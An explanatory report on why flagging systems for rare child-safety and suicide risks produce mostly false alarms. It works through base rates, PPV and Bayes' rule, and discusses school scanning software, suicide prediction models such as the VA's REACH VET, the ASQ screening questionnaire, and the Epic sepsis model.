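# Base rates, false alarms and alert fatigue in AI systems that flag child safety risks

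## How a rare problem makes most alarms false

Schools, social media platforms and chatbot companies run software that scans what children write and warns an adult when the text suggests danger. The danger is most often self-harm or suicide, bullying, or grooming, in which an adult builds a child's trust to sexually abuse the child. The software puts a *flag* on each message, account or student it picks out. In some organisations, staff then check the flag, a step known as human review. A flag becomes an *alert* once it goes to someone who has to respond, such as a counsellor, a parent or a school nurse.

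The person who receives an alert needs to know how likely it is to be right. Suppose a vendor truthfully reports that its system flags 90% of the students who are in crisis and leaves 95% of the others alone. In a district where few students are in crisis at any one time, the chance that an alert is right can be below 4%, though a parent might reasonably assume it is about 90%. This can happen even if the software isn't faulty, because students who are not in crisis are so numerous that a small error rate among them produces far more alerts than the few real cases can.

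### How text becomes a flag

These systems give each text a score and flag it if the score is above a chosen threshold. The oldest kind counts the words or phrases in a message that appear on a keyword list, and one match is often enough for a flag. "Kill myself" matches in a plea for help, a complaint about homework and a quotation from a novel. A list also misses any phrasing that its writers did not foresee. *PhreshPhish* (Dalton, Pargi and colleagues, 2025) describes the same weakness in lists of known phishing sites (web pages that imitate real ones to steal passwords), which miss any site that nobody has reported yet.

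A trained classifier is a statistical model fitted to thousands of messages that people have labelled as worrying or harmless. It gives each new message a score, usually between 0 and 1. A large language model, the kind of system behind chatbots, needs no such training set. An engineer gives it the conversation and an instruction, such as to rate the risk of suicide from 0 to 10, and uses the rating as the score. It can use far more context than a keyword list but needs more computing power.

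Even when the score looks like a probability, it is rarely the chance that this child is in danger. That chance also depends on how many children are in danger to begin with.

### Ten thousand students

Suppose a district has 10,000 students, of whom 20 are in crisis this week. The *base rate*, or prevalence, is the share of people examined who are true cases, here 0.2%. Suppose also that the software has the vendor's error rates and, for now, that every flag goes straight to a counsellor as an alert.

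| | In crisis | Not in crisis | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| Flagged | 18 | 499 | 517 |
| Not flagged | 2 | 9,481 | 9,483 |
| Total | 20 | 9,980 | 10,000 |

*Sensitivity*, or recall, is the share of true cases that the system flags, here 18 of 20, or 90%. *Specificity* is the share of non-cases that it correctly leaves alone, here 9,481 of 9,980, or 95%. The *false positive rate* is the share of non-cases that it wrongly flags, here 5%. These three measures are calculated from the columns of the table. The counsellor wants to know what share of flagged students are in crisis, which is calculated from the top row. This is the *positive predictive value* (PPV), or precision, and here it is 18 of 517, or 3.5%, about one in 29.

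The rule that connects the columns to the row is Bayes' rule. In words, the chance that a flagged student is in crisis depends on how common crises were before the flag, and on how much more often the system flags students in crisis than students who are not. As a formula:

PPV = (sensitivity × base rate) ÷ [(sensitivity × base rate) + (false positive rate × (1 − base rate))]

With the district's numbers this is 0.0018 ÷ (0.0018 + 0.0499), which gives 3.5% again.

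The calculation is easier to do in one's head with odds. Before any flag, the odds that a given student is in crisis are 20 to 9,980, or 1 to 499. The system flags 90% of students in crisis and 5% of other students, so it is 18 times as likely to flag a student in crisis. Multiplying the initial odds by 18 gives odds of 18 to 499 after a flag.

The same step explains why a score of 0.9 does not mean a 90% chance. If a classifier learned from equal numbers of worrying and harmless messages, and its scores are accurate probabilities for that mixture, a score of 0.9 means odds of 9 to 1. Among students whose odds start at 1 to 499, the same score means odds of 9 to 499, or a chance of less than 2%.

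A flag is still informative if it raises the chance of a crisis seventeenfold, to 3.5%. That may be enough to justify a quiet conversation with a counsellor, but it is a poor basis for sending police to a house at night. Jia, Yuan and colleagues (2026), in *Trustworthy synthetic visual media*, make the same distinction for software that detects AI-generated images, where a score can be good enough to decide what to review first but "far too weak for a public accusation".

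### What raises the share of true alerts

Better sensitivity barely raises PPV. If the software flagged all 20 students in crisis, PPV would go from 3.5% to 3.9%. Specificity matters far more because it determines how many of the 9,980 students who are not in crisis get flagged. The table keeps sensitivity at 90% throughout.

| Students in crisis | Specificity | True alerts | False alerts | PPV |
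|---|---|---|---|---|
| 20 | 95% | 18 | 499 | 3.5% |
| 20 | 99% | 18 | 100 | 15% |
| 20 | 99.9% | 18 | 10 | 64% |
| 200 | 95% | 180 | 490 | 27% |

The last row shows the original software in a district with ten times as many students in crisis. The number of false alerts hardly changes, and PPV rises to 27%. When a problem is rare, most alerts are right only if the false positive rate is lower than roughly the sensitivity multiplied by the base rate. In the first district that product is 0.18%, so for most alerts to be right, the software would have to wrongly flag fewer than about 18 of the 9,980 students not in crisis.

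A district cannot reach the 64% PPV just by raising the threshold, because a stricter threshold flags fewer real messages as well as fewer harmless ones. How much sensitivity it loses depends on how far apart the two groups' scores are. Suppose the two groups' scores follow bell curves of the same width, spaced so that one threshold gives 90% sensitivity and 95% specificity. Raising the threshold until specificity reaches 99% cuts sensitivity to about 73%. At 99.9% specificity, sensitivity is about 43%, PPV is 47%, and the software misses 11 of the 20 students. The table rows that pair 99% or 99.9% specificity with 90% sensitivity describe a better classifier, which the district would have to buy or build.

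### Adding a human reviewer

Many organisations have a person review each flag before it becomes an alert. Suppose the district's reviewer confirms 90% of the real cases and dismisses 90% of the false ones. Of the 18 true flags, about 16 go on to the counsellor, and of the 499 false ones, about 50. The counsellor now gets 66 alerts instead of 517, and PPV rises from 3.5% to a little over 24%. Sensitivity falls to 81% (0.9 × 0.9), since both the software and the reviewer now have to recognise a student in crisis.

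The reviewer reads all 517 flags to find those 16. Alert fatigue, the tendency to respond more slowly or not at all as unimportant alerts pile up, can affect the reviewer as easily as the counsellor, and the reviewer's performance will then fall below 90%.

The calculation also assumes that the reviewer's mistakes are independent of the software's, which is probably false. The 499 harmless messages that the software flagged are the song lyrics, dark jokes and English essays that most resemble a crisis, and a reviewer who sees only the same short excerpt will find many of them alarming too. If the reviewer dismisses half of the 499 rather than nine-tenths, about 250 go through and PPV is 6%.

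Among the real cases, the overlap has the opposite effect. The students a reviewer would have doubted may be the same ones whose messages scored too low for a flag. The reviewer would then confirm nearly all of the 18, and sensitivity would stay close to 90%. Shared mistakes therefore make review safer than the simple calculation suggests, but much less useful as a filter. Jia and colleagues give a similar warning about combining tools that authenticate images, since results that look independent may be wrong together. Review adds most when the reviewer has information the software lacked, such as the rest of the conversation or comments from the student's teacher.

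### The base rate depends on what counts as a case

This report has not yet defined "in crisis", and US suicide figures show how much the base rate depends on the definition. The Centers for Disease Control and Prevention (CDC) surveys high-school students every two years, and its *Youth Health in Focus* (2026) describes the survey as nationally representative. CDC's *Mental Health and Suicide Risks* (2026) reports that in the 2025 survey, 14% of students had seriously considered suicide in the previous year, 12% had made a plan, 6% had attempted it, and 1% had needed treatment from a doctor or nurse after an attempt. Deaths are far rarer. *U.S.A. Suicide* (Drapeau and McIntosh, 2026), a data sheet from the National Council for Suicide Prevention, counts 2,106 at ages 15 to 19 in 2024, a rate of 9.4 per 100,000, or about one a year among 10,000 teenagers.

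Here is the same software, at 90% sensitivity and 95% specificity, with each of these as its target in a district of 10,000.

| Target, over one year | True cases | True alerts | False alerts | PPV |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Seriously considered suicide | 1,400 | 1,260 | 430 | 75% |
| Attempted suicide | 600 | 540 | 470 | 53% |
| Needed treatment after an attempt | 100 | 90 | 495 | 15% |
| Died by suicide | about 1 | fewer than 1 | 500 | 0.2% |

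The bottom row favors the software because it assumes that a coming suicide is as easy to detect from text as a passing suicidal thought. Even so, there are about 590 false alerts for each true one. A company that reports that three-quarters of its alerts are correct and a critic who reports that almost none of them prevents a death could both be describing the same product.

The base rate depends on the time window as much as on the target. The 14% are students who considered suicide at some point in twelve months. If a student did so in October and the software flags a joke in May, a check against the yearly survey question would count that flag as correct, though it gave the counsellor no information about the student's risk in May. Someone deciding whether to phone a family tonight needs the rate for tonight, or at most for this week. If 600 attempts are spread evenly over 52 weeks, with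 one attempt per student, about 12 students in 10,000 make an attempt in a given week, which is of the same order as the 20 students in the worked example. PPV for attempts then falls from 53% to about 2%.

Surveys also give different figures for what looks like the same quantity. *Mental Health and Suicide Statistics*, from the Jed Foundation, a US suicide-prevention charity, cites a federal estimate that 2.7% of those aged 12 to 17 attempted suicide in a year, less than half of CDC's 6%. The younger age band explains some of the gap, and the different survey method probably explains more. For deaths, the Children's Safety Network, a US resource centre for preventing injuries to children, gives a rate of 6.3 per 100,000 at ages 10 to 19. Younger children, who die by suicide much less often, bring that average down.

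The rate also changes over time. CDC's figure for attempts was 10% in 2021. If a system's error rates had stayed constant, its PPV for attempts would have fallen from 67% in 2021 to 53% in 2025, purely because fewer students were attempting suicide. The rate also differs between groups of students. In 2025, 8% of girls and 5% of boys reported an attempt, so an alert about a girl would be right 61% of the time and an alert about a boy 49%. If the system were predicting death by suicide instead, alerts about boys would be right more often than alerts about girls, since boys aged 15 to 19 are about two and a half times as likely as girls to die by suicide, according to the Jed Foundation.

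### Messages, conversations, students, years

The figures so far count each student once, but most software scans messages, and the unit of counting changes every figure. In this example, each of the 10,000 students sends 100 messages a week, in conversations of ten. Each of the 20 students in crisis writes five alarming messages, all in one conversation. The classifier is much better than before, with a sensitivity of 90% and a specificity of 99.9% on each message, and it makes errors at random. A conversation or a student counts as flagged if any of their messages is flagged. The last row covers a school year of 36 weeks, with 20 different students in crisis each week.

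| What one counts | Number examined | True cases | Specificity | Wrongly flagged | PPV |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Messages in a week | 1,000,000 | 100 | 99.9% | 1,000 | 8.3% |
| Conversations in a week | 100,000 | 20 | 99.0% | 995 | 2.0% |
| Students in a week | 10,000 | 20 | 90.5% | 950 | 2.1% |
| Students in a school year | 10,000 | 720 | 2.7% | 9,027 | 7.4% |

With a false positive rate of one message in a thousand, a student who is not in crisis and sends a hundred messages in a week has nearly a one in ten chance of being flagged that week. Over the school year, 97% of such students are flagged at least once. Multiple messages also make the software more likely to detect a student who is in crisis. It misses one alarming message in ten, but it has five chances to detect each of these students, so it finds practically all of them.

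PPV is higher for messages than for students because the true flags cluster. Ninety of them come from 20 students, while the thousand false ones come from about 950. Real errors are not spread randomly across students. If a hundred students who write horror stories accounted for all thousand false flags, PPV by student would be 17%, about twice the figure by message. A student in crisis who writes obliquely may also be missed all five times, so the near-perfect sensitivity is too optimistic. A school therefore cannot work out from a vendor's statement that "8% of flags are correct" how many of the students it calls in will need help. It needs the count by student and the period that count covers.

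Changing the unit can also change what counts as success. Ho, Khushu and Raza (2026), in *Evaluating Deception, Not Just Deepfakes*, argue this about fraud by video call, where researchers usually test whether a detector can label a single clip as fake. They propose judging the whole interaction instead, and giving no credit for a correct detection that comes after the victim has sent the money. In child safety, a flag on a message that a student sends after a suicide attempt would be a success in a count of messages but a failure in a count of students helped in time.

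### Why good test results do not answer the question

Developers commonly test a classifier on a balanced set, with as many worrying examples as harmless ones, because a random sample of a school's messages would contain almost no real cases. But a balanced set has a base rate of 50%, far higher than a school's. The table compares how the same classifier, with 90% sensitivity and 95% specificity, performs on a test of 1,000 students in crisis and 1,000 who are not, and in the original district.

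| Measure | Balanced test | District of 10,000 |
|---|---|---|
| Accuracy | 92.5% | 95.0% |
| PPV | 94.7% | 3.5% |
| F1 | 0.92 | 0.07 |
| Area under the ROC curve | 0.98 | 0.98 |

*Accuracy* is the share of all decisions that are correct. It is higher in the district, where 29 out of 30 alerts are wrong, because most of the correct decisions are about students who were never in difficulty. Software that never flagged anyone would be 99.8% accurate there.

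*F1* is the harmonic mean of precision and recall, an average that stays low if either of them is low. False alarms lower it, so an F1 calculated from the district's own data would show the problem. An F1 of 0.92 from a balanced test would not, because its precision was measured on the test's mix of cases.

The *ROC curve* plots sensitivity against the false positive rate at every possible threshold. The area under it equals the chance that a randomly chosen true case scores higher than a randomly chosen non-case, and is 0.98 for the bell curves described earlier. The area doesn't depend on the base rate, so it is the same in both columns. That makes it a fair way to compare classifiers, but it leaves out the factor that most affects the counsellor's weekly workload. It also averages over thresholds that no school would use, including those that flag half the students.

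Huang, Wan and Ou (2026), in *Prevalence Determines Precision*, measured the gap on real financial data, where they could check every detection against official calendars. Their detector looked for the sudden price jumps that follow major economic announcements, and they ran it on several lists of dates. On the Federal Reserve's meeting dates, all of which had an announcement, none of its detections was false. On the first Fridays of each month, 82% of which had an announcement, 9% of its detections were false. On ordinary business days, about one in ten of which had an announcement, 82% of its detections were false. Averaging the precision on the first two lists would have given an estimate of 95.5% for the business days. The actual precision was 18.3%, close to the 17.7% predicted by Bayes' rule.

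Huang and colleagues conclude that sensitivity and the false positive rate carry over from one setting to another while precision does not. The first part of that conclusion calls for some caution, because the detector found 90% of the announcements on the Federal Reserve's dates but only about two-thirds on the other lists, and the successful prediction used each list's own sensitivity. Error rates carry over only to the extent that the cases are similar. A school might see its software's sensitivity drop because its students write in different slang, or in Spanish. Pooling results hides such differences. Across all the lists, 59% of detections were false, but no single list had that rate. A vendor that reports one precision figure for all its client districts hides the differences between them in the same way.

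Phishing researchers have begun to test classifiers at realistic base rates. Dalton and colleagues blame unrealistic base rates in older datasets for overly optimistic results, and their own benchmark sets the share of phishing pages at five levels between 0.05% and 5%, a range that includes the 0.2% in the worked example. They also took many of their harmless pages from the real browsing of more than six million people, and removed test pages that closely resembled pages in the training set. Both steps help keep the test from understating the false positive rate. A child-safety test whose harmless examples are all about football practice will make any classifier's false positive rate look too low, because the harmless messages that cause false alarms in use are lyrics and jokes.

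The size of the test set also matters, even when its examples are realistic. If a classifier makes no mistakes on 1,000 harmless messages, the usual statistical rule of thumb still allows for a false positive rate of up to 0.3%. If the same rate applied to students, the 9,980 in the district who are not in crisis would generate about 30 false alerts, compared with 18 true ones.

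## Predicting and screening for suicide risk in health care

Medical researchers faced this problem decades before schools did. In 1954 the psychologist Albert Rosen used suicidal patients as his example of how hard it is to predict infrequent events. Medical researchers can also compare each prediction with what later happened to the person, which schools usually can't do, but they need death certificates for this. At the US Department of Veterans Affairs (VA), which runs the country's largest integrated health system, local sites report only about one in three suicides among patients, according to McCarthy in *Clinically Based Suicide Prevention*. A hospital that checked its alerts only against its own reports would therefore count some correct alerts as false.

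### Models built on health records

A suicide prediction model uses a patient's existing health records, such as diagnoses, prescriptions, hospital visits and earlier attempts, to estimate the chance that the patient will attempt or die by suicide within a set period. Belsher and colleagues (2019), in *Prediction Models for Suicide Attempts and Deaths*, reviewed 17 studies of 64 models, covering more than 14 million people in five countries. Most of the models had an overall accuracy of 0.80 or higher, but PPV was 1% or less for most predictions of death by suicide. They also simulated the models at realistic suicide rates, found very low PPVs under every set of assumptions, and concluded that the models were not ready for clinical use.

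Suicide attempts are much more common than suicide deaths, so flags for attempts are correct more often. *Predicting Suicide Attempts and Suicide Deaths Following Outpatient Visits* describes two models built by researchers in seven US health systems, one for attempts and one for deaths. The 5% of mental health visits that each model scored highest accounted for 43% of later attempts and 48% of deaths, respectively. Within 90 days, 5.4% of the patients flagged for an attempt had made one, and 0.26% of those flagged for suicide had died by it. The two models ranked patients about equally well, with areas under the ROC curve of 0.85 and 0.86, so nearly all of this twentyfold difference in positive predictive value comes from the base rate.

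Since then, developers have turned to machine learning, which searches large datasets for combinations of factors that a clinician might not consider. Spittal, Guo and colleagues (2025), in *Machine learning algorithms and their predictive accuracy for suicide and self-harm*, pooled 53 studies with 35 million records. In the studies that followed a whole group of patients over time, the algorithms flagged 45% of those who later died by suicide and 46% of those who later needed hospital treatment for self-harm, and classified the rest as "low risk". Specificity was 95% for both outcomes, and PPV was 6% for suicide and 17% for self-harm. Spittal and colleagues judged this accuracy no better than that of the paper questionnaires clinicians have used for decades.

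If anything, the pooled results overstate how well the algorithms perform. When a study reported several follow-up periods, the team used the longest, which gives the highest PPV, and when it reported several algorithms, they used the best one. They rated only three of the 53 studies as having a low risk of bias.

Pooled sensitivity for self-harm was 82% in case-control studies, compared with 46% in studies that followed whole groups. In a case-control study, researchers start with people who have already harmed themselves and pick comparison patients who have not, often in equal numbers. Choosing patients this way can inflate sensitivity as well as PPV, probably because the comparison patients are easier to tell apart from the cases than a clinic's ordinary patients are.

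Two of the studies of young people show how much the base rate can affect PPV. One used 600 children treated in emergency departments, 47% of them cases, and its model had a PPV of 90%. The other followed 8,366 patients aged 10 to 18 who had come to an emergency department for any reason. Within a year, 0.7% of them needed treatment for self-harm, and the model's PPV was 5%. But a flag from the first model multiplied the odds of self-harm by about ten and a flag from the second by about seven, so the models differed much less than their PPVs did. With the second group's base rate, the first model's PPV would have been about 7%.

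That multiplier is the positive likelihood ratio, which is sensitivity divided by the false positive rate. It was 18 for the imaginary school software described earlier and between 6.5 and 9.9 in the pooled studies. Spittal and colleagues calculated what a ratio of 10 would give in different populations.

| People, and the outcome predicted over one year | Base rate | PPV |
|---|---|---|
| General population, suicide | 0.01% | 0.1% |
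| Patients leaving a psychiatric hospital, suicide | 0.5% | 4.8% |
| Patients treated for self-harm, suicide | 2% | 17% |
| Patients treated for self-harm, further self-harm | 16% | 66% |

The PPV in the bottom row looks useful partly because it is measured over a year, which also raised the PPV of the school software. Among patients leaving a psychiatric hospital, 6.5% harm themselves within a year and 2.1% within four weeks. At the four-week rate, even a likelihood ratio of 20, twice what the algorithms achieved, gives a PPV of 30%.

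Research on adolescents since 2025 follows the same pattern. *Predictive Performance of Machine Learning for Suicide in Adolescents*, a 2025 meta-analysis, reports good discrimination for suicide attempts, with an area under the ROC curve of 0.84. For self-injury without suicidal intent, it reports 51% sensitivity and 96% specificity. In *Machine learning strategies for predicting pediatric suicidal behaviors* (February 2026), the best model for suicide attempts in a Brazilian paediatric emergency service had a PPV of about 34%, with 71% sensitivity and 76% specificity. That is a positive likelihood ratio of only about 3, so PPV would be about 6% in a group where 2% of patients were cases.

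### REACH VET

The largest test of such a model in everyday care is the VA's REACH VET programme, which began nationally in 2017. Once a month, software calculates a risk score for every patient who has used VA health care in the previous two years, about 6.3 million people. The original version used 61 variables, including age, diagnoses, medication, use of services and earlier suicide attempts. At each of 141 facilities, the software flags the 0.1% of patients with the highest scores, which is about 6,300 people a month in total, or roughly 45 per facility.

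A coordinator at the facility sees the names on a dashboard, then finds and contacts the clinician responsible for each patient. The clinician reviews the patient's care and considers changes, such as more frequent contact, help with coping, or a safety plan, which sets out what the patient will do in a crisis. The clinician then contacts the patient and records what was done. Staff took time to adopt the routine. In McCarthy's figures, clinicians acknowledged 51% of the flagged patients in March 2017, 91% in December 2018 and 99% in September 2021.

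*Evaluating the accuracy of the Veterans Health Administration's REACH VET* (Harris, Finlay and Meerwijk, 2025) measured how often the flags were right, using data from five months of 2018. On average, 179 patients died by suicide in the 30 days after scoring, and 3.4 of them were among the 6,276 flagged. The table compares these results with those from the seven health systems.

| People flagged | Outcome | Sensitivity | PPV |
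|---|---|---|---|
| VA, top 0.1% of patients | Suicide within 30 days | 1.9% | 0.054% |
| VA, top 0.1% of patients | Attempt or suicide within 30 days | 14.5% | 5.2% |
| Seven systems, top 5% of mental health visits | Suicide within 90 days | 48% | 0.26% |
| Seven systems, top 5% of mental health visits | Attempt within 90 days | 43% | 5.4% |

The VA flagged about 1,850 patients for each one who died by suicide that month, even though the model's specificity was 99.9%. The fixed quota is part of the reason. With about 180 suicides a month and 6,300 flags, a model that never missed a suicide would still have a PPV of only 2.8%. The quota also explains much of the low sensitivity. The VA could catch more cases by flagging the top 5% of its patients, as in the other study, but its clinicians would then have to review more than 300,000 people each month.

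A higher base rate raised the positive predictive value (PPV) only a little. Veterans with recent involvement in the criminal legal system died by suicide at more than twice the rate of VA patients overall, but PPV for suicide in this group was still only 0.1%. Harris and colleagues add that the programme was already running in 2018, so clinicians may have prevented some of the deaths that would have made a flag correct, an effect the researchers think was small.

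The programme's effect on patients is harder to measure than the accuracy of its flags, because the algorithm flags patients when they are at their worst and many would improve anyway. McCarthy, Cooper and colleagues (2021), in *Evaluation of the Recovery Engagement and Coordination for Health–Veterans Enhanced Treatment*, dealt with this by running the algorithm on 2014 and 2015 records to find the patients it would have flagged before the programme existed. They also tracked patients just below the cut-off before and after the programme began.

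The figures for suicide attempts show why the evaluation needed all four groups. Among flagged patients, the share with a recorded attempt fell by 10 percentage points from the six months before the flag to the six months after, but it also fell by 7 points in the earlier period, when nobody had acted on a flag. Among patients just below the cut-off, it fell by 4 points during the programme and 3 points before it. Subtracting these background changes leaves a reduction of about 2 points. Adjusting for age and sex raises the estimate to 5 points, so the size of the benefit depends considerably on the statistical model. Either figure could also be an underestimate, since staff who watch a patient more closely may record attempts they would otherwise have missed.

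Flagged patients also completed slightly more outpatient appointments, had fewer psychiatric admissions and emergency visits, and were more likely to get a new safety plan. Deaths did not change detectably. In the six months after a flag, 0.28% of patients died by suicide during the programme and 0.25% in the comparison period. *The REACH VET Program and Mortality Outcomes Among Veterans at High Risk* (Dent, Cooper and McCarthy, 2025) extended the follow-up to two years and again found no association with suicide deaths. Its two-year estimate is compatible with anything from about a third fewer suicides to a quarter more. By the paper's calculation, detecting a 10% difference over one year would take about 1.4 million patients, but the study had 266,246 observations in total. The evidence therefore shows no reduction in deaths but can't rule out a worthwhile one.

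In June 2025 the VA replaced the algorithm with REACH VET 2.0. Oak Ridge National Laboratory's summary of the new model, *Predictive analytics to direct clinical attention to complex patients*, describes 650 predictors and data from more than 7 million veterans. It reports that the model identifies cases better but gives no figures. The new version adds military sexual trauma and intimate partner violence as risk factors and drops race and ethnicity, according to *Congress Pushes VA to Expand Use of AI to Flag Suicide Risk* (2025). Journalists had reported that the old version treated being a white man as a stronger sign of risk than other factors. The programme has flagged more than 130,000 veterans since it began (Government Executive, 2025).

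### Asking young patients directly

A nurse can ask patients about suicide directly instead of inferring risk from their records. The Ask Suicide-Screening Questions (ASQ), a questionnaire for young hospital patients, takes less than two minutes. It has four yes-or-no questions: whether the patient has wished to be dead in the past few weeks, whether they have felt in that time that they or their family would be better off if they were dead, whether they have had thoughts of killing themselves in the past week, and whether they have ever tried to kill themselves. A yes to any question is a positive screen, and many hospitals treat a refusal to answer the same way. If the screen is positive, the nurse asks a fifth question, about current thoughts of suicide, to decide how urgent the case is.

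Horowitz and colleagues (2012), in *Ask Suicide-Screening Questions (ASQ)*, tried 17 candidate questions on 524 patients aged 10 to 21 in three children's emergency departments and chose four. They checked the answers against a reference standard, a longer questionnaire about suicidal thoughts. The ASQ's sensitivity was 96.9% and its specificity 87.6%, which give a PPV of 29% if 5% of a department's patients have serious suicidal thoughts, and 66% if 20% do. *Urdu-Language Translation and Validation of the Ask Suicide-Screening Questions (ASQ) Tool* reports a PPV of 52% in a study where clinicians judged 23% of the patients to be at risk. Those patients were aged 15 to 45, so most were adults.

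These PPVs are far higher than those of the prediction models, mainly because the questionnaire asks about the patient's current thoughts and the reference standard asks about much the same thing on the same day. Accuracy drops when researchers check the ASQ against later events. DeVylder, Ryan and colleagues (2019), in *Assessment of Selective and Universal Screening for Suicide Risk*, followed 15,003 patients aged 8 to 18 whom nurses had screened at the Johns Hopkins children's emergency department in Baltimore. For predicting a return visit over suicidal thoughts or behaviour, sensitivity was 77% and specificity 85%. *Prediction of Suicide Attempts and Suicide-Related Events Among Adolescents* reports 67% and 84% from a later study in the same department.

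The share of children who screen positive depends on whom the hospital screens. From 2013 to 2016, the Johns Hopkins nurses screened only children with a psychiatric or behavioural problem, and about three in ten were positive. In 2017 and 2018 they also screened patients aged 10 and over who had come in for medical reasons, and 7.8% (806 of 10,337) were positive. Over an average follow-up of one year, this second group made 118 suicide-related return visits, and no one in it died by suicide. Even if each visit had come from a different child with a positive screen, the PPV for a return visit would have been under 15%, so the true PPV was lower still. However, some children may have gone to other hospitals, and others may not have come back because screening led to help.

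Some children at risk of suicide answer no to screening questions. Of 1,162 patients who had come to Johns Hopkins because of suicidal thoughts or behaviour, 150 (13%) screened negative. (The paper's text gives 14.8%, after dividing by the number who screened positive.) Some adults at risk also answer no. Among VA patients whom staff had asked about suicidal thoughts on a standard depression questionnaire, 72% of suicides were among those who had screened negative, by McCarthy's figures. Other patients are never asked. In an American Indian health service described in *Combining Machine Learning Models and Screening to Enhance Suicide Risk Identification*, staff completed the ASQ in 62.7% of the cases that required it.

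Screening did, however, find children whom the department would otherwise have had no reason to ask about suicide. More than half of the positive screens at Johns Hopkins came from children who had arrived with some other complaint. A larger and more recent study, *Feasibility and importance of universal suicide screening in a pediatric emergency department*, screened 17,332 patients aged 10 to 18 with a combination of two questionnaires. It classified 7.0% as high risk, 2.1% as moderate risk, 7.0% as low risk and the rest as minimal risk. Among patients who came back within six months, those in the high-risk group were 15.5 times as likely as those in the minimal-risk group to have attempted suicide, and those in the low-risk group were 7.1 times as likely. Screening also added to the department's workload, since about 2,800 young people in two years were above minimal risk, or nearly four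 a day.

### Whether to screen at all

A screening programme needs more than an accurate test. The usual standard goes back to ten principles that Max Wilson and Gunnar Jungner wrote for the World Health Organization in 1968. Among other things, the condition should be an important health problem with an accepted treatment and a suitable test that people find acceptable, and the cost should be in proportion to total medical spending. Later authors consolidated these and newer proposals into 12 principles, and Spittal and colleagues assessed the machine-learning algorithms against those 12.

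They found that the algorithms clearly met one of the twelve criteria, since researchers understand reasonably well how common suicide and self-harm are and in whom. The algorithms partly met another, which requires an agreed course of action after a positive result, and appeared to fail the remaining ten. A better algorithm could fix only two of these failures, by performing well enough and giving results that staff can interpret. Two others require a clear target population and an understanding of how the condition develops. The last six require enough staff and services to follow up in time, coordination with the wider health system, public acceptance, a full economic evaluation, clear goals with a check on whether the programme meets them, and benefits that outweigh the harms.

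The US Preventive Services Task Force, a panel independent of the government, grades preventive care by weighing its benefits against its harms. Its current statement, *Depression and Suicide Risk in Children and Adolescents* (2022), recommends screening adolescents aged 12 to 18 for major depression, with moderate certainty of a moderate benefit. The Task Force makes no recommendation for or against screening children and adolescents for suicide risk because it found too little evidence on the benefits and harms. It reached the same conclusion about suicide screening for adolescents and adults in 2014. The 2022 statement covers children with no diagnosed mental health condition and no recognised signs of depression or suicide risk, which describes most of the students whom school software scans.

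Hospitals have gone ahead with screening regardless. The Joint Commission, which accredits US hospitals, recommends suicide screening for patients seeking behavioural health care. Since July 2019 it has required accredited organisations to use validated tools for patients at risk. The two bodies disagree less than they appear to, because the Joint Commission is mainly concerned with people who are already mental health patients, and their base rate is much higher.

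### When a low PPV is acceptable

Defenders of screening and prediction reply that the acceptable PPV depends on what happens to the people wrongly flagged. If PPV is 5% and the response is a phone call from a nurse who asks how the patient is doing, nineteen unnecessary calls may be justified to reach one person about to attempt suicide. In *Suicide prediction models* (2019), Kessler and colleagues address the critics' claim that low PPV and sensitivity leave these tools with no clinical value. They agree that the existing tools are suboptimal and recommend ways to improve them.

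*Accuracy requirements for cost-effective suicide risk prediction among primary care patients* gives the best evidence that acting on a model's flags can be worth the money even when most of them are wrong. It simulated US adults with a primary care doctor and estimated how accurate a model would have to be. Spittal and colleagues report that, at a specificity of 95%, a programme of contacting patients and following up could be cost-effective with a sensitivity of only 17%, while cognitive behavioural therapy, which is more expensive, needed 36%. The first threshold is a likelihood ratio of 3.4, so if 2 in 1,000 patients attempted suicide in a year, fewer than 1% of flags would be right. The calculation takes the benefit of each treatment from published studies, so it holds only if the treatment works as well on people flagged by a model.

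REACH VET comes closest to a practical test of whether mild follow-up can help even when most flags are false alarms. Its follow-up is mild, and recorded suicide attempts fell somewhat, although about 95% of flagged patients made no attempt in the following month. This supports the idea that such follow-up can reduce attempts, but it remains unproven for deaths.

Spittal and colleagues object that hospitals do not need a prediction to offer cheap and kind follow-up. Safety planning, brief contact after discharge and cognitive behavioural therapy all reduce repeated self-harm, and hospitals can offer them to everyone they treat for it. If a hospital offers this help only to patients above a cut-off, most of those who will harm themselves again get none of it, and their "low risk" label may falsely reassure staff. This argument is convincing for patients whom a hospital is already treating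 after self-harm. It is harder to apply to 6.3 million veterans, or to every child who visits an emergency department, because nobody can fully assess all of them and somebody has to decide whom to call first.

There is less evidence to support tolerating false alarms when screening children. The cost simulation and the REACH VET results come from adults, and the Task Force found too little evidence to say whether screening helps or harms young people. At Johns Hopkins, hospital staff further evaluated children who screened positive on the ASQ, and those children received an emergency psychiatric assessment only when necessary. The case for tolerating false alarms there depends on this second step, which takes place in a hospital with clinicians on hand and the child present.

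## Hospital alarms and why staff stop responding

Gentle follow-up can justify a low PPV only if staff follow up on the alerts. Hospitals are a good place to check whether they keep doing so, because hospital computers log each alert and often what the doctor or nurse did next.

### The Epic Sepsis Model

Sepsis is a life-threatening reaction to an infection, and patients do better when treatment starts early. In 2018 Epic Systems, which sells electronic health records, released a model that estimates each patient's risk of sepsis every 15 minutes from data in the record. Hundreds of US hospitals installed it. Andrew Wong, Karandeep Singh and others at the University of Michigan tested it on 38,455 hospital stays in their health system and published the results in *JAMA Internal Medicine* in 2021. The table counts each stay once, and counts it as an alert if the score reached 6 out of 100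 at any point.

| | Sepsis | No sepsis | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| Alert | 843 | 6,128 | 6,971 |
| No alert | 1,709 | 29,775 | 31,484 |
| Total | 2,552 | 35,903 | 38,455 |

The model flagged 33% of the stays that involved sepsis (its sensitivity), and 12% of the stays it flagged involved sepsis (its positive predictive value, or PPV). It raised an alert in 18% of all stays, though only 7% involved sepsis. An alert roughly doubled the estimated odds of sepsis, whereas a flag from the hypothetical school software multiplied the estimated odds of a crisis by 18.

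A doctor who examined each patient only once, at the first alert, would see about eight patients for every true case of sepsis. A doctor who went back every time the score passed the threshold, looking for sepsis in the next four hours, would need 109 evaluations per case, according to Healthcare Innovation's *Sparking debate, researchers question validity of Epic's sepsis prediction model*. The difference comes from the unit counted and the time window, as with messages and students.

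Many of the correct alerts also came too late to help. Only 183 of the 2,552 patients with sepsis had both an alert and a delay in getting antibiotics, so about one alert in 38 identified a patient with sepsis whom doctors were not already treating promptly. The University of Michigan's *Widely used AI tool for early sepsis detection* (2024) suggests this is because some of the model's inputs, such as blood tests and antibiotic orders, may enter the record when a clinician already suspects sepsis.

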